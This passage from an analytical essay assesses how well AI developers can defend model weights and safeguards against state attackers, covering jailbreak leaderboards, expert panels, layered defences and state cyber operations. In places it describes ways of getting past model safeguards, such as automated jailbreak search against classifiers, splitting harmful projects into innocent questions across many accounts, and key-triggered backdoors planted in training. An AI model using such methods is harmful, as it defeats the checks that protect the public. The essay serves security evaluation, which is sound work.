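Both lower prices are within the $1,000 that RAND allots to an amateur. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The full report contradicts this, because neither the random nor the expert-guided attacks on that model included a universal jailbreak for biology.

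The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, because none of the tested attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, if 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, there is 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of possible attacks are universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues calculate what an attacker would spend on average to find one if the true share were at that limit. If the share is lower, the average cost is higher, and if no universal jailbreak exists, an attacker cannot find one at any cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same figure in biology, so it mostly reflects the size of the test and does not measure how strong Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is.

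Even 0.3% of 100 million possible attacks is 300,000, so the test can't rule out that many universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 within FAR.AI's own toolkit. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful attacks that people identified in a validation sample, although none of those successes were against the earlier Claude and GPT models in the sample.

The floor applies only to an attacker who draws random attacks from this toolkit. A better method could cost less, and the one red-teamer's results give a rough idea of how much less. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model.

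Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they would cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies and colleagues, 2026), one of their examples, reports universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. The automated search relied only on whether the filter flagged each attempt. It triggers many flags, so a developer could block the account, but a state could spread the search over thousands of accounts.

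A jailbreak can exist even when a test has no successes. Anthropic believed US officials had learned of a method for jailbreaking Fable. That method may have worked on too few requests to count as universal, or it may have used a technique that FAR.AI's toolkit lacks.

### An attacker with its own scientists

A universal jailbreak is most useful to someone who needs help with every step of a project. A state's weapons chemists already know most of the steps and may need only one answer. A method that works on 10% of requests wouldn't meet FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, but it would be enough for these chemists, because they could rephrase the question until it worked and recognise a correct reply. The FAR.AI tests didn't check whether answers were accurate, so they can't show how much an expert would gain from a partial or slightly wrong one.

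Experts can also avoid the safeguards by dividing a project into questions that are harmless individually. A filter that checks one answer at a time then has nothing to block, and a state can send each question from a different account. Timm and colleagues left this approach untested because they chose technical requests that would be hard to present as innocent, which makes grading more reliable. Somebody who steals only the filters can also practise on a private copy without setting off any flags.

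However, a state with its own weapons laboratories may have little use for a chatbot's help with chemistry. It may gain more from prompt injection against assistants inside a foreign ministry or a defence company, where the aim is to make the model take actions. System design offers its strongest guarantees against that kind of attack.

A state might also tamper with the model during training, which would make the contrived models in Ball and colleagues' proofs more relevant. In one of their theorems, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no filter without that key can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has shown that a saboteur could train such behaviour into a leading model, but if one did, red teams without the key could test the model for years without seeing it misbehave.

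## Expert judgement and independent layers of defence

No test or proof can show that every technician will refuse a bribe, or that a state has no better method of attack than the published ones. A developer has to ask people with relevant experience about these questions. RAND based its benchmark for SL5, the list of measures it recommends for that level, mainly on the judgement of such people.

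### How RAND turned opinions into levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others had previously worked at such companies. Six were prominent security specialists from elsewhere in industry, two were experts on insider threats, and six were government national security staff. The government staff, who were the most likely to have first-hand knowledge of a top-priority state operation, made up less than a fifth of the interviewees.

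RAND compiled its list of 38 attack methods from the interviews and written sources. The methods fall into nine categories, such as supply chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence (recruiting or planting people). A method qualified if RAND found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The last rule let RAND use knowledge that no literature search would find, but readers can't check that testimony.

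The experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each attacker category was to carry out each method successfully. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. These are some of the results:

| Attack method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
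|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so the 5 for bribery does not mean that an OC5 attacker would probably succeed with a bribe at an SL5 facility. Success also includes any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, not only a complete theft. None of the scores estimates the chance that an SL5 system would resist an OC5 operation, which is what an SL5 claim is about.

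RAND used the scores to assign security measures to levels. A measure goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack method it is meant to stop, so measures against planted employees would start at SL4. This rule treats a chance of success of up to 20% as small enough to ignore. Eight methods score 1 for every attacker up to OC3. If each had a 10% chance of working, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would work 57% of the time.

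RAND used the experts' scores only as a starting point, then revised the lists in further rounds of consultation. It sought compromises where experts disagreed and followed no strict formula. Most experts had commented on only a minority of the methods, and some had given ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages.

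Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the procedure for research know-how, using 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score may mean that half the experts thought an attack feasible and half did not, which is different from everyone giving it a 50% chance. The researchers also compared the perceived strength of attackers with that of the defences, and used the gaps to adjust their levels. This comparison is closer to what a developer needs to know, although both estimates are still opinions.

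### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

RAND's experts largely agreed about attackers up to OC3 and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed on details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing the SL3 measures were enough to believing no measures would be.

The experts' opinions varied relatively little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. They disagreed especially about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. An OC5 operation differs from a criminal one largely in its access to such methods, so the experts disagreed about the attacks that matter most at SL5.

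The experts also disagreed about defences. Some thought limits on outgoing data extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or impossible. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, 100 people can run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 can use an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and 20 can copy them. These figures are judgements, and RAND publishes no calculation behind them.

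An average can hide such a split. If half of a panel gives a system a 95% chance of resisting a state and the other half gives it 5%, the average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. The average is also a poor guide to action. The extra measures at SL4 and SL5 are unnecessary if SL3 is enough, and futile if nothing can hinder an OC5 operation. They are worth buying only if the truth is between these two views.

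Averaging does improve accuracy when experts make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It helps much less when they make the same ones. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

experts with independent errors. For 32 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. The actual correlation is unknown, but people who have read the same incident reports and worked at the same few companies probably share some blind spots.

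The same caution applies to agreement between documents. Thiergart and colleagues consulted many more people for their draft standard, including a technical group of about 100. But three of the experts they thank, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, also appear in RAND's acknowledgements, and the two RAND reports on weights and know-how share two authors. Thiergart and colleagues do, however, list some disagreements as open questions and ask for evidence that could change the draft's requirements.

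### Expertise without feedback

An expert is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are well calibrated when they predict rain, because they forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through practice and feedback.

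Security specialists get plenty of feedback about criminals, who attack often and whose victims usually find out, but little about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. RAND's experts agreed about criminals but disagreed about states, as one would expect if feedback brings opinions together. Their agreement on OC1 to OC3 doesn't prove them right, but there is at least a good reason for it.

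Eminent specialists can be overconfident even about physical questions in their own field. In the 1970s, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment on clay could rise before it collapsed. Each engineer gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. When the embankment was raised until it failed, none of the seven ranges contained the actual height. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

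Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a partial remedy. He asks experts questions from their field whose answers he knows, then gives more weight to the experts who are accurate and honest about their uncertainty. RAND's published method has no such step. RAND did reject opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack it had already carried out. Herley's argument implies that this check can correct underestimates of attackers but not overestimates.

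An expert panel on state attacks could answer test questions about past operations that are now public. Good scores would be encouraging, but would show skill only on operations that somebody discovered.

### Two, four and eight layers

RAND's clearest response to unknown attacks is redundancy. Its benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team should believe that each layer would hold even if attackers had completely defeated all the others. Testers examine every layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days and find unexpected methods faster, but RAND does not explain why it should double at each level.

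Suppose that an OC5 attacker has a 50% chance of defeating any given layer. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of defeating all eight is

0.5^8 ≈ 0.0039, or about 0.4%

Eight mediocre defences would then make an excellent one. Now add a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats every layer at once:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.054, or about 5.4%

The attacker's chance is now nearly 14 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

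| Number of layers | All fall, if independent | All fall, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 5.0% |

Doubling the layers from eight to sixteen barely helps. Keeping eight layers and halving the chance of a common cause lowers the total chance that every layer fails to 2.9%. A developer that already has several good layers should therefore look for what they have in common before paying for more.

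A privileged insider, such as an administrator who manages the encryption keys, the monitoring and the door system, can disable all three layers, however different their technology. RAND recommends single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, from SL1 upwards. Compromising it can have the same effect if several layers accept its logins.

Layers of defence can also fail together if they share a supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, and a state that controlled such an update could do worse. A processor flaw like Spectre could also undermine several layers if they all run on the affected chips.

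Buying from different suppliers helps only if they make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. More than one program failed on 1,255 of a million tests, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and engineers at two encryption companies may too.

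Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because they face the same attacker. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an OC5 operation is strong enough to defeat each layer 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is weak enough to do so only 10% of the time. The overall chance for any one layer is still 50%. But the chance that all eight fall is now

0.5 × 0.9^8 + 0.5 × 0.1^8 ≈ 0.22, or about 22%

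This is 55 times the original figure. RAND's experts disagreed about OC5 at least as widely as this example assumes, so simply multiplying the layers' probabilities doesn't account for their disagreement.

### Common causes in nuclear plants and aircraft

Engineers in other fields have studied this problem for decades. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and each could work without the others, which is roughly how RAND defines independence for security layers. But lines from all three ran close together through the tail, and debris from the engine disabled them all.

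The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has concluded from operating experience and risk assessments that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. Bäckström, He and colleagues note that such failures break the independence assumption in standard risk models, so the probability of one failure depends on whether another has occurred (*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, 2026).

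Nuclear engineers can estimate the size of the effect because they record failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the usual measure, the alpha factor:

*α*ₖ = (failure events that involve exactly *k* components) / (all failure events)

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they give an *α*₂ of about 1.1%. Even this small value makes it much more likely that both pumps in a pair will fail together. If each pump fails on one start in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one start in a million. With an *α*₂ of 1.1%, both will fail on about one start in 47,000, roughly 20 times as often.

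The rates don't transfer well even within a nuclear plant. For the same pumps, *α*₂ is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Before data on particular components were added, the starting estimates for strainers were two to three times the general ones, while those for pumps were 40% to 70% lower. A developer therefore can't borrow a nuclear figure for a data centre, and the 5% in the earlier calculation is only an illustration. The nuclear rates also describe failures that happen by chance, whereas a state will look for equipment that the layers share.

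The estimates are harder to make when failures are rare. The US database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the shortage of failures may require new methods. Developers of SL5 systems have even less data, since nobody has yet operated one.

For digital controls whose failure could affect several systems, Ma and colleagues recommend modelling the dependencies explicitly instead of applying a general failure rate. Aircraft designers similarly check each part of an aircraft for systems that one fire or burst engine could destroy together. A developer can do this without knowing any probabilities, by listing the people, suppliers, chips, keys and buildings that each of its eight layers relies on and looking for any that appear under more than one layer.

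### When there is nothing better

A developer still has to decide how many guards to hire and which suppliers to trust, and it can't wait for data on OC5 attacks that may never become public. If it ignores the specialists, it will rely on managers who know less. Some of RAND's interviewees also knew of attacks that outsiders couldn't have counted, so expert opinion can reflect evidence that published records lack.

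An expert panel, like a red team, is more useful for finding weaknesses in a defence than for certifying that none remain. One expert who describes a way to steal the weights may be right even if the other 31 had never thought of it, and engineers can often check the idea.

In the 1990s, a committee advising US authorities on earthquake risks to nuclear plants faced a similar lack of data and similar disagreement among experts. It asked analysts to represent the centre, body and range of informed technical opinion. For SL5, this would mean that a panel publishes the spread of its estimates and the reasons behind them, so that a developer could see whether its claim depends on the optimistic ones.

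Some of the experts' numbers also refer to things that researchers can measure later, though no such measurement exists for the number eight. One version of RAND's SL5 benchmark allows at most 50 gigabytes of data to leave the isolated network each month. Two years later, Brown and colleagues' work on compression suggested that a thief might shrink a two-terabyte model to 125 gigabytes, which could leave in two and a half months under that limit. The thief would still have to get past the several people RAND requires to approve anything that leaves, but developers now have a specific reason to lower the limit.

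## Why state attackers are hard to simulate

A developer can hire people to imitate a state attacker. They need examples to work from, and the only public ones are state operations that somebody discovered. A few of these are known in enough detail to compare with what a hired team can do.

### What the discovered operations required

Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. RAND counts at least four zero-days in the malware, but software was only part of the effort. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on similar centrifuges at its own nuclear site. In 2019, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get the malware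 into the plant. Red teams don't recruit spies, and few can afford a working copy of their target to practice on.

Isolated networks are a regular target. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years. ESET suspected states in every case, and many of the programs ran unnoticed for years. An attacker can also get defenders to break the isolation themselves, for example by disrupting an important service and waiting for hurried staff to connect a debugging device. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks record about 300 unintended communications a year. A patient attacker may need only one of these in the right place.

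Operation Triangulation, which infected the iPhones of staff at the Russian security company Kaspersky, shows what attackers can do with a large supply of software flaws. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who work for Kaspersky, reconstructed the attack and found that it used four zero-days. It began with an invisible message whose attachment the phone processed without any action by the user. A flaw in a font instruction dating from the early 1990s let the attachment run code. A second flaw gave that code access to the phone's entire physical memory, and a third let it bypass a hardware protection on the most sensitive parts. The code then erased its traces and opened an invisible web page, which checked whether the phone belonged to an intended victim. The attackers used the fourth flaw, in the Safari browser, only after the phone passed this check, as a step toward installing spyware.

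To exploit the third flaw, the attackers wrote data to registers (small storage locations in the chip) that Apple's own software never uses. The chip accepted the data only with a correct check code. Larin and colleagues found no reference to these registers in Apple's software or published source code. They don't know how the attackers learned about the registers, although Apple may once have revealed them by mistake. Kaspersky has not named a culprit, but Russia's security service blamed the United States, so a state operation is a reasonable inference. A red team would have had little chance of inventing this technique, although it could copy it today.

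The SolarWinds attackers reached their targets through a supplier, which a red team can't do without the consent of the supplier and all its other customers. SolarWinds sells software for managing networks, and by its own account it had intruders in its systems by September 2019. They altered the process that builds its software, so that from March 2020 the company signed and distributed their malware. About 18,000 customers installed it. The malware lay dormant for up to two weeks on each machine, and the attackers pursued only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company's analysts thought more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it. Nobody has confirmed this guess, but it matches the size of RAND's OC5 operation.

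States also use methods that outsiders have not yet discovered. Flame, spy malware that came to light in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature. Its makers had exploited a weakness in MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Academics had demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, but when the cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed Flame, he found a variant of the attack that nobody had published. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes some much longer delays:

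| Method or weakness | Known or present from | Public from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions | Second World War | 1985 | about 40 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | around 1990 | about 15 years |
| Shortened key in the export version of TETRA, an encryption standard for police radio | 1995 | 2023 | 28 years |

The TETRA weakness cut the key to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer can find it quickly by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. It is not clear which states exploited this, or for how long. The table also leaves out every method that is still secret, so we can't learn the typical gap from it.

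### How long a secret flaw stays useful

A zero-day loses its value when the vendor repairs the flaw after somebody else finds it, or happens to rewrite the faulty code. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart measured how long this takes, using more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group's collection.

On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure, with a likely range of 5.39 to 8.84 years for the average (The Hill, *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years*). About a quarter of flaws survived for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or longer, and severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones (The Intercept, 2017). *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) puts the chance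 that outsiders independently find the same flaw at 5.7% a year, but notes that this figure depends heavily on the time interval examined. At that rate, a state with 50 zero-days would lose about three a year to rediscovery.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and may not be typical. Logan Brown, who runs a company that sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about one year on average and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). He added that vendors had been patching much more in the preceding five years. Ablon and Bogart's data start in 2002, so they may partly reflect a period when vendors patched less.

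This disagreement matters less for a state than for a red team. Suppose a state begins a two-year operation with ten zero-days that would work against its target, and each disappears independently at a constant rate. If the average lifetime is 6.9 years, each has a 75% chance of lasting the two years, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in a million. If the average is one year, each has only a 14% chance, but the probability that at least one survives is still

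1 − (1 − 0.135)^10 ≈ 0.77, or about 77%

The state can also replace the zero-days it loses. A red team that has bought only one faces the 14% or the 75% directly, so which figure is right matters a great deal to it.

Newer figures count zero-days but don't show how long they last. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers used nearly 100 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. RAND cites an average of 30 a year since 2014, from another Google team. The higher recent counts could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. They also include only the zero-days that defenders caught, so they are a poor guide to how long the others last.

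### The operations nobody discovered

The known operations became public partly because something went wrong, so a red team that copies them is imitating attackers who got caught. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and a small Belarusian security company found it in 2010 after a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting. FireEye, a security company, investigated after the SolarWinds attackers registered a new phone on an employee's account. The Triangulation attackers spied on Kaspersky, a company that studies malware. Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its own Wi-Fi network in 2023, and then found traces of infection going back to 2019.

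Better-hidden operations are less likely to enter the public record. Suppose that states carry out 80 crude operations, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 20 refined ones, each with a 5% chance. The public will learn of about 40 crude operations and one refined one, and will conclude that refined operations make up about 2% of the total, when the true share is 20%.

The public record probably understates theft more than sabotage. Victims tend to discover sabotage because they investigate when equipment such as centrifuges breaks. Theft of weights is easier to miss because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and working.

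Detection bias suggests that states can do more than the public record shows, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much more. The delays in RAND's catalogue limit speculation somewhat, because they show that outsiders eventually learn of some secret methods, and that those methods were clever but not magical.

The same bias affects the best-known statement about the theft of AI models. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, said that as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights. This is compatible with the one or two leaks that RAND counts, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, because both apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately.

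How reassuring this is depends on the thief. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a criminal gang has stolen a certain model, and that such a theft would have become public 80% of the time, perhaps through a ransom demand. If nothing has become public, the probability falls to

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

If only 10% of a state's thefts become public, the same lack of public reports lowers the probability of a theft from 20% to about 18%. The developer has therefore learned almost nothing about states, even though it has learned a good deal about criminals.

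The statement can also become outdated without any new theft, if an earlier one is discovered. Four years passed between the first known Triangulation infections and their discovery, and at that pace a theft in 2025 might not come to light until 2029. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of a different sort of copying, which did not involve taking any weights. It said the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and trained their own models on those exchanges.

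### What a red team may not do

In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings. Two testers got into a county courthouse at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed their authorisation letter, but the sheriff had them arrested because he thought the state had no right to approve a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and took months to drop the case. The testers had their client's permission and had only picked locks, which is mild compared with what an intelligence service does.

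TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial institutions, forbids testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. Any responsible client would set similar limits, because the employee is a real person who never agreed to be extorted. Time and money restrict testers as well. Red teams therefore replace the forbidden or unaffordable step with something milder:

| What a state can do | What stops a red team | A possible substitute |
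|---|---|---|
| Bribe or extort an employee | Criminal law, harm to the employee | Have a volunteer play the traitor |
| Get an agent hired and wait | The contract lasts weeks or months | Start with an ordinary employee's account |
| Hide an implant in hardware before delivery | The manufacturer and carrier have not consented | Plant a harmless device in a machine the client owns |
| Use stockpiled zero-days | Their price, and the risk of exposing them | Assume that a chosen program is already under hostile control |
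| Wait years for a mistake | Cost | Ask the client to make the mistake on purpose |

States place agents in technology companies. In July 2024, the American security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that a remote software engineer it had hired was North Korean. He had used a stolen identity to pass four video interviews and a background check, and malware began loading on his laptop as soon as it arrived. The case is known partly because the company noticed within hours.

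TIBER-EU calls help of this sort a "leg-up": if the testers can't complete a stage in time, the client gives them what they would have gained from it. This is a better method than it may sound. The probability of a theft through a bribed employee is

P(theft) = P(bribe succeeds) × P(theft, given a bribed employee)

The red team can't measure the first factor, but it can investigate the second by starting with the employee's access. If the developer then sets the first factor to 1, it gets an upper limit for this route without having to estimate how easily its staff can be bribed. DARPA's researchers used the same logic when they gave a red team administrator rights inside the verified quadcopter.

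But a client can only grant an advantage that somebody has thought of. Before Triangulation became public, the designer of an iPhone test might have assumed that attackers could read and write all of the phone's memory. He would probably still have treated the hardware protection, the phone's last line of defence, as intact, because nothing in the firmware or documentation pointed to the registers that bypass it. The test would have missed a bypass that attackers were already using.

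At SL3, RAND's benchmarks include testing by an elite, well-funded external team, which has the advantages of receiving the system's design and code and playing the part of an insider. SL4 adds deliberate attempts to get weights out of the building, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and staff with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 is the benchmark for resisting top-priority state operations, but the only new measure RAND lists there under testing is a proactive search for crucial vulnerabilities such as zero-days. RAND does not ask for a simulation of a top-priority state operation even at this level.

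### How far the Pentagon's red teams fall short

Some of these limits don't apply to military red teams. They work for the same state as their target, they can use classified intelligence about foreign attackers, and there are many of them. The US Defense Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has monitored their performance for more than a decade. Its findings are relevant to Nevo's proposal that American military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, because they show how well such agencies test their own government's systems.

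DOT&E has repeatedly found that the teams can't fully portray an advanced state. The *Cyber Assessments* chapter of its report for the 2019 financial year described a "widening gap" between the teams' capabilities and those of nation-states, and warned that tests without a representative attacker may give network owners a false sense of confidence. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that its ability to test against teams portraying nation-states was still limited by persistent shortages of money and staff.

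State attackers are hard to simulate partly because a typical exercise or test lasts only one or two weeks. DOT&E also runs persistent cyber operations, in which a team stays on a network for much longer and can work more stealthily. In the mid-2010s, DOT&E judged these operations far better at imitating a persistent state attacker. But they occupy red teams that are already scarce, and demand for those teams had more than doubled by then. State attackers spend years developing new tools. Defense One's *The Teams Who Test US Cyber Defenses Aren’t Being Tough Enough* (2019) reports that even the best red teams were overbooked, and that the teams had neither the time nor the funding to develop new tools.

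Military commands also restrict what the testers may do to working networks, which is understandable because a realistic attack can interrupt operations. Nextgov's *Combatant commands vulnerable to cyber attacks* (2017) describes DOT&E's recommendation to relax the restrictions that prevent realistic tests.

MeriTalk summarised results from 50 tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other events. In some of these, red teams found it harder to break in than before. However, DOT&E estimated that the defences were not improving faster than foreign attackers. A falling success rate for testers shows that defenders have gained on the testers, but they may still have lost ground to foreign attackers.

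The office sent its latest annual report to Congress in March 2026 (DOT&E, 2026). In the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, it asks for more red-team staff, more realistic target networks and imitation opponents, and expertise in cloud systems, radio-based data links, and the use of AI for attack and defence. Meanwhile, the office itself has shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it dropped 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list after the defence secretary ordered cuts in 2025. Some had been cancelled or merged, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

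DOT&E has an interest in reporting shortages, since its reports are partly requests for money. It doesn't publish a measurement of the gap, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind its view of foreign states. Still, an office that wanted to look successful would be unlikely to say for years that its tests might create false confidence, and the causes it names are ordinary and believable.

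Commercial red teams might do better in some respects, since they can pay more and many of them know cloud systems well, an area where DOT&E wants more expertise. But they lack classified intelligence, and a developer that rents its servers can't authorise them to attack the cloud provider. The Pentagon, as a cloud customer, has the same difficulty. In its report for 2023, DOT&E called for red teams to imitate advanced attackers against the providers' own infrastructure, testing that the department's cloud contracts and recent legislation already required.

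An intelligence agency could supply what both groups lack, but it has a reason not to. The US government has a formal process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for its own use. If an agency used a secret flaw in a test, the developer's engineers would want to fix it, and the agency might lose access to targets abroad. The agency could test with older flaws instead, but the developer would again face a weaker attacker than the one in its claim.

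### Tests of government agencies and banks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests the networks of public bodies and infrastructure companies by attacking them, and has published detailed accounts of several of these assessments. In 2022 its team sent targeted phishing emails to staff at a large infrastructure organisation, got onto the network and moved between sites. A second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system. The defenders did not notice the attack, even when the team was deliberately conspicuous to provoke a response.

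In 2023 CISA ran a long assessment of a federal agency, designed to resemble a state operation, without warning the agency's defenders. The team broke into a web server through a known flaw that the agency had not patched. After CISA told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, they took more than two weeks to install the patch. The team couldn't move from that part of the network to the Windows computers, so it used phishing to break into those separately. It then found unprotected administrator passwords, took control of the whole Windows network, and moved on to another organisation that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders did not detect the team during this phase.

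In a third case, which CISA published in late 2024, the team entered an infrastructure company through a hidden access program that an earlier security tester had left behind.

These tests were valuable to the organisations, but they provide little evidence about OC5 attackers, because the team never needed OC5 methods. When a team can take over a network with phishing and an old flaw, the test can't show how much more a state would have achieved. CISA also chose which assessments to describe and what lessons to draw from them, so the published cases can't be used to calculate a success rate. If the same team failed against an AI developer, that would show only that the developer had dealt with weaknesses that a federal agency had overlooked.

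Banks undergo more elaborate tests. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. In both, one team of specialists studies which attackers threaten a particular bank and how they work. Another team uses this research to plan scenarios and attack the bank's live systems, while only a handful of the bank's employees know about the test. The bank, the testers and the supervisors then review the attack. Under current EU rules, large institutions must take such a test about every three years, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks.

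Twelve weeks is long by commercial standards, and a test on live systems avoids the risk that a copy differs from the original. The scenarios are also more relevant than a generic list of attacks. But the specialists build them from intelligence about known attackers, so detection bias affects the test's design. They can tell the red team to imitate the SolarWinds attackers, but not attackers whose methods nobody has recognised.

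Individual test results are confidential, but the Bank of England's yearly summaries mostly describe familiar problems, such as poor control of access rights, badly configured systems, and staff who fall for social engineering. CISA's experience has been similar. Banks are among the most heavily regulated and best-funded defenders in the private sector, but skilled testers given three months still find ordinary ways in.

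### AI systems as substitute attackers

AI models don't get overbooked, and a developer can run many copies at once. The UK AI Security Institute measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that it builds. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to stealing protected data. The institute estimated in one publication that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and in another that the expert would need 20.

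In a paper from March 2026, the institute compared seven models released since August 2024. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single attempt reached step 22. In April, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version did so in six of ten. The newer version also finished a range that imitates an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

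These networks are easier targets than a defended data centre. They have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. Someone stealing weights over months has to avoid attention throughout, and the ranges don't measure that ability. The tasks are also short. An OC5 operation's 1.8 million working hours a year equal 90,000 of the 20-hour exercises, but a state's engineers build on one another's work rather than repeating the same exercise, as Stuxnet's makers did when they tested their malware on real centrifuges.

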